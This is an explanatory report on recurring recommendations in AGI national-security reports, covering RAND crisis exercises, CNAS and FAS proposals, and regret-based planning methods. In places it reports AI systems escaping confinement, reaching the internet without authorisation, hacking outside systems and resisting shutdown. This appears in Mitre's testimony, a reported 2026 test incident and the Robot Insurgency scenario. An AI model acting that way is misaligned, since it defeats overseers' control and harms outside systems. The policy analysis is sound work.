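# Recommendations that recur across national-security reports on AGI, and what their recurrence shows

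## What are the national-security reports on AGI, and who writes them?

National-security reports on artificial general intelligence (AGI) discuss how AI as capable as a human being could affect the safety of states, and what governments should do before it exists. Defence and intelligence think tanks write most of them, for officials and legislators. The futures they describe range from a halt in technical progress to machines that nobody can switch off, but their advice varies much less.

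The main authors are these:

- RAND is an American non-profit research organisation with a long history in defence analysis. It launched an initiative on AGI in December 2023, as two of its researchers, Mitre and Predd, recount in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of crisis simulations.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy.
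- The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a non-profit that makes recommendations on American technological competitiveness. It began with Eric Schmidt, once chief executive of Google, as the forum post *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy* notes.
- The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has a programme on dangers that could cripple or destroy humanity, such as nuclear war and pandemics.
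- The Institute for Progress, or IFP, publishes on emerging technology and high-skilled immigration.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a smaller think tank that works on AI policy alone.
- The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), in Waterloo, Ontario, works on international rules for AI, among other subjects.

### The basic terms

A RAND newsletter introducing eight possible futures defined AGI as AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can. Other definitions require less. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), Oliver Stephenson defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks, including AI research, at least as well as a skilled human. Because AGI in Stephenson's sense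 can do AI research, it can help build its successor, so progress might speed up sharply once it exists. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds humans in virtually every domain.

The same system could therefore count as AGI for one institution but not for another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term". Participants in a September 2025 FAS roundtable in the US Capitol wanted policymakers to watch for particular abilities instead, such as automating research or working for long periods without supervision.

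Experts also disagree on how close AGI is. On 16 November 2026, Sytsma and colleagues (2026) still described it as hypothetical in *Infinite Potential*, a RAND series of exercise reports. Three days later, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in the trade publication Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, so they are worth stealing. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres.

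Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an FAS proposal for a stronger government testing body, recommends testing for, among other things, dangerous capabilities, potential use as a weapon, and goals or behaviour such as deception and power-seeking. In the US government, this work belongs mainly to the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

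### Why security institutions write about AGI

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, relied on secrecy, central control and government dominance. Participants in the FAS roundtable observed that none of this holds for AI, where private firms do most of the work and much of the research is open and international. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, made the same point in a video accompanying his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He said that government is not developing this technology, so its staff have to make an effort to understand it.

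CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) found AI expertise concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up" and voluntary information-sharing arrangements already in difficulty. The companies lack both the national-security knowledge and the commercial motive to manage the risks as the state would want. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) treats company revenue as a security question because commercial incentives will affect which capabilities appear and who gets them. Defence ministries also hope to become customers of these companies. According to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), frontier models could speed up intelligence analysis and support cyber operations and military planning.

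*AI National Security Scenarios*, a CIGI report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026), sketches five paths to 2030. At the low end, AI barely improves and governments mainly have to deal with misuse of existing systems. At the high end, many AGI systems working in parallel produce superintelligence, which threatens humanity's existence if nobody can control it.

Some people at the FAS roundtable thought AGI was too incoherent or too distant an idea to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. Mitre and Predd accept that its timing and implications are uncertain, but argue that assuming AGI away would leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt" when it arrived. This argument rests on the size of the stakes, so it supports doing some planning but doesn't help in choosing between preparations. RAS-NSA (2026), a Canadian network of security researchers, extended the argument to countries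 with no prospect of building AGI, saying that Canada has every reason to plan for AGI because Canada will not build it.

Officials have begun to address AGI. In December 2025, Congress passed a defence law requiring the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who analysed the law, note that the committee's remit expressly includes AGI.

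Many national-security professionals are worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) announced a survey in which a majority of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of AI leadership. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance…* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that dozens of respondents put the odds of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher, and that nearly half of all respondents had served in the Defense Department. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to AGI, supported the survey.

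### The kinds of document

A scenario set describes several possible futures, chosen to cover the main uncertainties, without predicting which will happen. Cass-Beggs and da Mota built theirs from three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier. They took the scenarios to a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which CIGI held jointly with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people from the security services, AI research and industry attended. In "The Corked Bottle", one of RAND's eight scenarios, the world stops AGI development after a large malfunction.

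In crisis exercises, participants respond to a single imagined future. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND runs them. Ten to sixteen participants meet for two hours, usually playing the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the National Security Adviser. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, they first learn of a massive cyberattack that nobody can trace. About a week later in game time, they learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. In both turns, they must recommend a response to the president. Note-takers record what the players needed to know, which capabilities they wished they had, and which plans they wanted ready. RAND ran this scenario four times. Sytsma and colleagues drew on 26 games about economic disruption, held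 between April 2025 and May 2026.

An exercise like this produces a list of what well-informed players want. In the Robot Insurgency games, the players wanted, among other things, a faster way to analyse hostile AI models, and many pointed out that most people who can do this analysis work in private firms. The games did not test whether such a capability would have stopped the attack.

Strategy papers argue for a course of action, and two papers can argue for opposite ones. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (January 2025), a memo for the incoming president that also appeared as a *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, calls for several "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project to beat China to AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), sees serious danger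 in an all-out race. It proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict, an approach inspired by the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Congressional testimony is shorter and usually condenses research published elsewhere. Commission reports carry more official weight because Congress sets up the commissions. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, replied that such a contest would be a "suicide race".

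### Mitre and Predd's five problems

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a RAND paper that sorted the dangers of AGI into five "hard national security problems". Mitre presented them to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee the following month. Mitre opened by asking what the US government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

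The first problem is a decisive weapon that appears suddenly. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a single strike leaves the enemy unable to strike back in kind. Whoever had it first would hold a large, though perhaps brief, advantage, and rivals would know it.

National power can also shift without any such weapon. If AGI made hidden forces much easier to find, states that depend on concealment would lose power relative to states with good sensors and the skill to use the new software. Mitre interprets military history as showing that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Participants in the FAS roundtable saw this idea in China's "AI Plus" policy, which emphasizes spreading AI through existing industries.

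A third danger is that AGI might help people build weapons they could not build alone. It might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to a non-expert each step in making virulent malware, for example. Mitre conceded that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is far from building one, but thought that other technologies were lowering the practical barriers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, took 119 participants through ten exercises on AI-aided biological threats, including the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

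Fourth, AGI might become an actor in its own right. Mitre described a system with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its confinement, operates across the internet and resists being turned off because that would defeat its objective. This was hypothetical when he testified. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet without authorisation and hacked into outside systems. Scanlon and Egan of CNAS called it the first publicly known incident of its kind. The incident fell well short of the independent world actor in Mitre's testimony, though it also began with an escape from confinement.

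The last problem, instability, can arise even if AGI does not exist. A government that believes a rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead may attack or rearm before that happens, even if the belief is wrong. Mitre compared this to the miscalculations people feared in the Cold War. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania devoted a collection to the subject, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

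In a June 2025 talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse. For instance, a crash programme to get the decisive weapon first would increase the fears behind the fifth problem. A measure that helped with some or all of the five and worsened none would be unusual and valuable.

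### Six measures and a question

Six preparations recur across these documents in spite of such tensions:

- technical experts on the government's own staff;
- compute under public control;
- the capacity to evaluate models;
- security for model weights;
- early state access, meaning that a government can test or use a frontier model before its public release, sometimes on classified networks;
- public money for research on alignment, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and on interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside them.

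These measures may recur because they are robust, meaning that they would serve acceptably in nearly all the futures considered. People at the FAS roundtable took this view of their own list, which overlaps with this one, and spoke of "no-regrets" actions that need no confident prediction about AI. But the same institutions might have proposed the measures anyway, since some of their methods and plans predate their work on AGI. RAND adapted its AGI exercises from a crisis-game method that its researchers had described by 2003, and SCSP's memo on AGI refers readers to the action plans for energy, chips and networks that SCSP had published in 2023 and 2024. The institutions may also share funders and staff, which could make their lists similar whether or not the measures are any good. Each of these explanations would account for the same recurring list, so counting how often a measure appears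 cannot decide between them.

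## Which recommendations recur, and which change with the scenario?

How often the six measures recur depends on which documents one picks and how strictly one counts. The comparison below uses a non-random sample of eight documents from six institutions. Each treats advanced AI as a security problem and calls for the US government to prepare for it. They range from SCSP's plan for reaching AGI before China to a document from the forum that FAS held with the Future of Life Institute, which opposes such a race.

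Three of the reports come from one RAND programme of crisis exercises, so they should not count as three independent sources: *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025); *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025); and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026). The others are SCSP's memo; CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*; the FAS forum report; *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, May 2026); and the America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*.

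"Central" means the measure is a main subject of a numbered or titled recommendation or, for the exercises, one of the main needs RAND's analysts identified from them. "Mentioned" means it comes up within another recommendation or as background. Some cells are judgement calls. The rows with an asterisk are based on RAND's published summaries or, for the America First Policy Institute, on its opening argument, so a dash in those rows doesn't show that the measure is absent.

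| Document | Government talent | Public compute | Evaluation | Weight security | Early state access | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Predd and colleagues, Two Moonshots* | – | – | Central | – | – | – |
| Smith and colleagues, Robot Insurgency | Mentioned | Absent | Central | Absent | Absent | Absent |
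| CNAS | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned |
| Federation of American Scientists | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
| Shenk and colleagues, Viral Uplift* | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Rosen and Covino | Central | Mentioned | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| America First Policy Institute* | – | – | – | Mentioned | – | – |

Evaluation is the only measure that is central in most rows. Technical staff come up in all five complete rows, though often in passing. The other four measures appear much less consistently. Public compute is central only for SCSP, and alignment research only for Rosen and Covino. Only CNAS's report and Rosen and Covino's memo touch on all six measures.

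SCSP's memo does not discuss testing models. It also does not discuss early access to companies' models, perhaps because SCSP wants the government to have its own AGI system. The memo's only sentence on weight security asks for clear guidelines and regulations. The America First Policy Institute argues more bluntly that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its frontier models, but weight security is not among CNAS's nine recommendations.

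The reports also agree less about evaluation than the column suggests, because they describe different jobs, and a team that is good at one may be little use for another. CNAS wants government experts to test models for help with biological or nuclear weapons, preferably before release, using classified knowledge that companies lack. FAS participants were thinking partly of the armed forces, which would not deploy an unreliable weapon and should hold AI to a similar standard. The players in Robot Insurgency needed to take apart a hostile AI agent during an attack, while those in Two Moonshots needed to check a company's claim to have reached AGI.

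### Three lists of recommendations

CNAS published its nine recommendations in November 2025. In short, they are to:

1. make CAISI the lead agency for AI risk and the government's centre of technical expertise and evaluation, with enough money to do the job;
2. get more information from AI companies, by protecting whistleblowers and by planning for compulsory disclosure and testing;
3. set up a working group on AI and national security under the White House science office and the National Security Council;
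4. write contingency plans for AI risks;
5. report regularly to Congress;
6. align policy with allies;
7. connect the agencies and companies that would have to handle an incident, partly through joint exercises;
8. review incidents afterwards and learn from them;
9. discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

For the first recommendation, CNAS estimated that CAISI needed $59.2 million a year, compared with the $10–20 million it received in fiscal year 2025. The estimate covers 100 staff at about $342,000 each including overheads, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for compute. Six months later, Rosen and Covino asked for at least $84 million.

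The fourth recommendation is about speed. A new federal regulation can take two to three years, so CNAS wants officials to work out in advance which legal powers they could use against each risk. For the eighth recommendation, CNAS proposes a review board with the power to compel companies to hand over information. An earlier board for cyber incidents lacked that power, and companies grew reluctant to cooperate with its last investigation.

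About 80 people took part in the FAS forum on 18 September 2025. Its organisers asked which "no-regrets" actions the government could take, so it is not very surprising that the participants came up with some. FAS drew six policy options from the discussion and its own later analysis:

- definitions of advanced AI that rest on what systems can do, with warning signs to watch for;
- government capacity for evaluation, testing and safety standards;
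- war games and contingency plans;
- regular channels for exchanging information with frontier developers;
- a coordination hub for the whole government;
- closer work with allies.

FAS notes that no individual participant necessarily endorses any of these recommendations. They summarize a conversation, so they are weaker evidence of consensus than a signed list would be. Stephenson's background papers for the forum also give reason to doubt the "no-regrets" label. He listed a wider range of options, including public compute and safeguards for model weights, and warned that many of them conflict. Some might be essential if AGI is imminent but "unnecessary or counterproductive" if AI develops gradually.

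Rosen and Covino wrote their memo after the AI company Anthropic judged the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release. Their ten recommendations are more specific than those of CNAS or FAS, and several respond to that case. They want CAISI to negotiate access to models that companies use internally, because existing agreements seem to cover only models meant for release, and the most capable systems may never be released. They also propose a reserve corps of security-cleared experts whom the government could call up in a crisis, and they want the Department of Energy to buy compute for safety research in secure facilities.

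Two other measures recur more often than most of the six. Crisis or contingency planning is central for CNAS, FAS, Rosen and Covino, and the Robot Insurgency players. A new body to coordinate the government's work on AI appears in four of the five complete rows, but the proposals differ on who should run it. CNAS wants two White House offices to lead a working group. FAS models its body on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies. Rosen and Covino would have the Director of National Intelligence combine information, with help from CAISI. SCSP proposes a six-month steering committee that reports to the president and a permanent team of strategists under the vice president.

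### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are a different kind of evidence, because the players have to respond to a crisis as well as prepare for one. Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the series' first year or so. Each run is a two-hour simulated meeting of senior officials, with 10 to 16 players who need no preparation. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future.

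Predd and colleagues ran Two Moonshots six times. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

The players' advice depended on what they feared most and what they expected of AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American progress. Those who put more weight on safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

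In Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, the opening cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts vehicles, drones, water and power. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players' responses split according to whom they blamed:

- If it was China, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
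- If it was terrorists, the United States needed a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If it was an AI agent outside anyone's control, the United States needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

It would be very hard to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. The players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They chose to strengthen cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and make plans to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. None of these steps is among the six measures.

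Two needs appeared in both scenarios. Players wanted the government to understand the technology well enough to judge quickly what it was being told. They also wanted arrangements in place beforehand. In Robot Insurgency this meant a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and in Two Moonshots it meant a framework for dealing with companies that develop advanced AI.

Other priorities changed with the crisis. In the Viral Uplift exercises, about an escaped AI-generated virus, players gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Shenk and colleagues also highlight proliferation monitoring and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. A government that prepared only for Robot Insurgency would have better backup systems for its power grid but might get no earlier warning of the virus.

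The players' shared wishes need to be read with some caution. RAND designed the exercises to collect them, so lists of capabilities and plans were inevitable. The mix of players also mattered. By Smith and colleagues' totals, 33 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were analysts at RAND or elsewhere and only 17 were current or former officials, so it is not surprising that they wanted more analysis. The format less easily explains why the players split over how to respond.

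### Proposals that do not recur

SCSP argues that the government can afford several Manhattan-style programmes at once because AGI does not depend on hardware alone. One programme would build a large computing cluster on a military base, under a general. None of the other documents with complete rows recommends anything similar. FAS participants thought a centralised state project to build AGI would be infeasible and might backfire.

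SCSP is also alone in asking for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn against the United States. The nearest equivalent in Rosen and Covino's memo is intelligence work to track rivals' computing power, models and talent. The Robot Insurgency players discussed attacks, including the use of electromagnetic pulse weapons, but their target was a rogue AI agent rather than another country's programme.

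None of the reports with complete rows supports halting AI development. CNAS argues explicitly against it, citing an open letter from early 2023 in which more than 1,000 signatories asked for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. It says the United States would have given up transformative breakthroughs if the pause had happened. This is a fair point about 2023, but it doesn't show that a halt would be wrong for much more dangerous systems.

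Some of the Two Moonshots players favored a broad deal with China, but others opposed it. RAND's newsletter issue *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) used the prisoner's dilemma to introduce the choice between racing and cooperating. In the dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Smaller agreements with China are less divisive. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency thought a back channel on rogue AI would help, and CNAS proposes that officials, academics and companies from both countries discuss how to respond to AI incidents.

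### Do preparations postpone the disputed choice?

These rejected or divisive proposals depend on questions that the Two Moonshots players could not agree on, such as whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead and whether rushing to AGI is more dangerous than coming second. Hiring engineers or writing a crisis plan doesn't require settling those questions, which probably explains much of the agreement on preparations.

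CNAS's second recommendation is the clearest example of putting off a disputed question. It doesn't settle whether testing should be compulsory, but recommends a plan for making it so in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. People on both sides could accept that, at least until somebody has to decide whether the voluntary arrangements have failed. Even SCSP, which is bold elsewhere, puts off some of the hardest questions. It says that the United States "needs a simple position" on the harms of open-source models but doesn't propose one, and its section on nationalisation asks for clarity about the roles of government and private companies.

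Testing a policy against a detailed scenario can show what this leaves undecided. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* tests legal liability for AI developers this way. In its example, an American company in 2027 is using an AI system to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether the system is aligned, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control of the system, or shut it down and give up the lead. Liability law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it would do little at this point. Several of the six measures would help only somewhat more. Skilled evaluators could tell the president more about the system, and better security might have kept the competitor further behind, but the president would still have to choose between continuing and shutting the system down.

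Postponing the choice can be sensible when the dispute is partly about facts. The Two Moonshots players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage, and good evidence on that might bring some of them closer together. It would not settle how much risk of losing control is worth accepting to stay ahead of China. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement on aims instead. They argue that humanity needs a way of living with AI that lets people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build it.

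Some preparations suit one policy more than others. SCSP's military cluster would be most useful to a government that had decided to race, and CNAS's plan for compulsory testing would be most useful to one that had decided to regulate.

Waiting is also risky. Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to address the most challenging scenarios immediately because there may be little time. CNAS warns that restrictions become much harder to impose once a dangerous system is in use, and that if a company openly released the weights of a model capable of catastrophic cyberattacks, the model would be virtually impossible to recall. A government could follow most of the advice in these documents and still make the choice by default if it waits.

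## What would make a recommendation robust across futures?

FAS participants and RAND's players both looked for "no-regret" steps. Very few preparations would qualify under the exact definition of regret used in decision theory.

Their methods belong to the study of decision-making under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are, how actions lead to results, or what the results are worth. Disputes about AGI involve all three. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how planning from a forecast fails in such conditions. Either officials cannot agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they become overconfident and the plan fails when events differ from the forecast.

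### Planning without a forecast

RAND researchers developed two of the main methods. James Dewar and three colleagues set out the older one in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), which they wrote for the US Army. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan depends.
2. Pick out the ones that could fail within the planning period.
3. Choose "signposts", meaning events that would show that an assumption is failing.
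4. Find "shaping" actions that make failure less likely.
5. Find "hedging" actions that prepare for failure anyway.

SCSP's plan to beat China to AGI, for example, makes the most sense if arriving first brings a lasting advantage. A signpost for that assumption would be the time Chinese developers take to match each new American model. Tighter security at American companies might lengthen that time, so it would be a shaping action. Defences against AGI in Chinese hands would be a hedge.

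Assumption-based planning finds the weak points of one plan. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes presented in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), uses computer models to compare many plans. In outline:

1. Analysts and officials agree on the options, the uncertain factors, the measures of success and a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run the model for every option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain factors.
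3. They look for what the failures have in common. One option might fail only when progress is fast and a rival is close behind.
4. They revise the options to remove these weaknesses, often by adding a signpost and a planned change of course, and run the model again.
5. They show officials the trade-offs that remain.

Officials do not need to assign a probability to each future at the start. They can first identify the conditions under which an option fails, then judge roughly whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about.

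### Regret in a worked example

Analysts often score the options by regret. Let V(a, s) be the value of taking action a in future s. The regret of that action in that future is

R(a, s) = max over b of V(b, s) − V(a, s)

where b ranges over all the available actions. Regret is therefore the gap between what the government got and the most it could have got in the same future. The minimax-regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, selects the action whose largest regret across all futures is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to schedules for cutting carbon emissions, with differently structured models taking the place of futures.

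Suppose a government can spend a fixed sum on one of four measures. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the measure's value compared with spending nothing, followed by its regret in brackets.

| Measure | Stall | Steady progress | US-China race | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team to test models | 1 (5) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 6 (0) | 5 |
| Security for model weights | 1 (5) | 3 (5) | 9 (1) | −2 (8) | 8 |
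| Help for firms adopting AI | 6 (0) | 8 (0) | 6 (4) | −1 (7) | 7 |
| Crash programme to build AGI | −2 (8) | 1 (7) | 10 (0) | −10 (16) | 16 |

In the race, the crash programme is worth 10 points, more than any other measure. The testing team is worth 5, so its regret there is 5. That is its largest regret in any future, and every other measure's largest regret is higher. The rule therefore selects the testing team, even though it is the best measure in only one of the four futures. Spending nothing has a largest regret of 10, which is still lower than the crash programme's.

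The result depends heavily on choices the analyst makes before calculating anything. An analyst who rules out loss of control would delete that column, and help for adoption would then rank first, with a largest regret of 4. It would also rank first if the analyst kept all four futures and minimised average regret, an alternative that *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* also considers. Its average regret is 2.75, against 3.5 for the testing team.

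Adding an option that nobody chooses can change which option minimax regret favors. If we add a retraining scheme worth 12 points in a stall and nothing in the other futures, the testing team falls 11 points short of the best option in a stall, so its largest regret rises to 11. The retraining scheme's own largest regret is 10. Help for adoption stays at 7 and now has the lowest, although the scores for adoption and testing have not changed. Critics of minimax regret regard this as a serious flaw. At the least, an analyst who claims that a measure has low regret should list the alternatives it was compared with.

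### Three meanings of "no-regret"

A person who calls a measure "no-regret" may be making any of three claims:

- **It is better than doing nothing in every future.** In the example only the testing team passes, because each of the other measures does harm somewhere.
- **It is close to the best use of the same money in every future.** No measure in the example passes. The testing team falls 5 points short both in a stall and in a race. This claim is the nearest to the formal definition, under which a no-regret measure has zero regret everywhere.
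- **It closes off no later option.** The table cannot test this claim, because it treats the decision as something the government makes once.

A measure can be robust in one sense but not in another. A short annual report on AI progress would probably do some good in every future and commit nobody to anything, but the money might achieve much more elsewhere. Openly releasing a powerful model's weights could be useful in most futures, but nobody could reverse it.

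The negative number for weight security in the example reflects a worry Marsh raises in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project. Very secure data centres could hide dangerous progress from outsiders as well as protect it from thieves. If that is right, security helps in one future and harms in another, so no amount of benefit in a race would make it better than nothing in *every* future. Experience couldn't settle the matter either if it all came from futures where security helps. A better response is to change the measure, which is the fourth step of robust decision making. For instance, the government could require companies with secure sites to report their progress to officials. That might turn the −2 into a positive number, though it would cost money and reduce secrecy.

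Keeping options open can greatly reduce regret. Suppose the government in the example spends its budget in two equal halves and learns which future it is in before spending the second. It could put the first half into the testing team and the second into whichever measure works best in that future. If half the money buys half the benefit, the largest regret falls from 5 points to 2.5.

This works only if officials recognise in time which future is unfolding and act on it. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in specified scenarios. A public authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Choosing the triggers would be difficult, since false alarms reduce credibility and missed warnings let harm accumulate. Mengesha also warns that without steady funding,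 live monitoring turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

### Scenarios without scores

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this tradition by name, because it cites both assumption-based planning and robust decision making. Its eight scenarios combine two degrees of centralisation (one leading developer or several) with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The team then tested and revised the scenarios in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts.

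They mostly use the method only to identify assumptions. In the scenario in which a coalition of democracies leads, they assume that the United States keeps its research lead, that a technical lead brings geopolitical advantage, and that developers can make AGI reliable. They acknowledge that the second assumption may be false, since a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits. They also point out that the government might have to invest much more if AGI is not commercially profitable. Such investment could serve as a hedge, but they make no specific policy recommendations and do not score any policies across the eight futures. They chose the scenarios for their potential impact rather than their likelihood, and included improbable ones.

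Cass-Beggs and da Mota do recommend policies, but their overview gives each future a different response:

| Future in 2030 | State of AI | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026 | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
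| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to prevent their development |

The table matches a response to each future, but a government doesn't know which future is coming, so it has to ask how each response would do in the other four. The last response is useful only if governments adopt it early, because nobody can prevent a system that already exists.

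Some of the advice carries over from one row to another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend stronger protection against AI-aided cyberattacks and biological weapons both in the stall and at the precipice. But their advice on adoption changes. They want governments to spread AI widely in the stall, whereas at the precipice they want governments to ask whether adoption has gone too fast and, if necessary, agree on international limits. In their general recommendations, they try to reconcile the two by promoting reliable tools while restricting automation in areas such as nuclear missile launch. That may work, but it is more complicated than "promote adoption".

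Their three variables produce 30 combinations, from which they chose five, favouring extreme ones because other planners neglect them. They left out the path where AI reaches human level by 2030 and stays there for a while, because they expect any such period to be very short. A measure that did well in all five scenarios could still do badly in some of the other 25.

### Sifting proposals by argument

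In August 2026 IFP responded to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to slow, or "pace", automated AI research. IFP thought the danger uncertain but serious enough to prepare for, and set five conditions for policies in the near term. They should:

1. target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
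3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

IFP then made 23 proposals that it says meet the conditions. The third condition, which concerns the future in which the danger never appears, is the closest to a test across futures. It is a sensible test for any insurance policy, but it allows a small loss, so it is slightly weaker than the claim that a measure beats doing nothing. The fourth and fifth conditions would rule out some measures that backfire. None of the five addresses whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

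Marsh used four broad ways in which the world might approach AGI:

- **Plan A:** the United States, China and others agree to slow the final approach and verify that everyone complies.
- **Plan B:** without a strong agreement, the US government helps to build a lead of at least a year, then spends that lead on alignment research. It also sabotages projects that will not cooperate.
- **Plan C:** companies race with little government involvement, but the leaders care somewhat about alignment and intend to slow down for it later.
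- **Plan D:** companies race, and the leading one is not concerned about alignment.

Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest and also the least likely. After tracing proposals through the four plans, Marsh was entirely comfortable with only a few: a joint committee of Congress on AGI, a register of AI chips and their owners, and a ready-made plan for refitting data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh put five others on a low-confidence list: highly secure data centres, preparations to sabotage rivals' data centres, export controls on AI chips, export controls on chipmaking equipment, and a Manhattan Project for AI.

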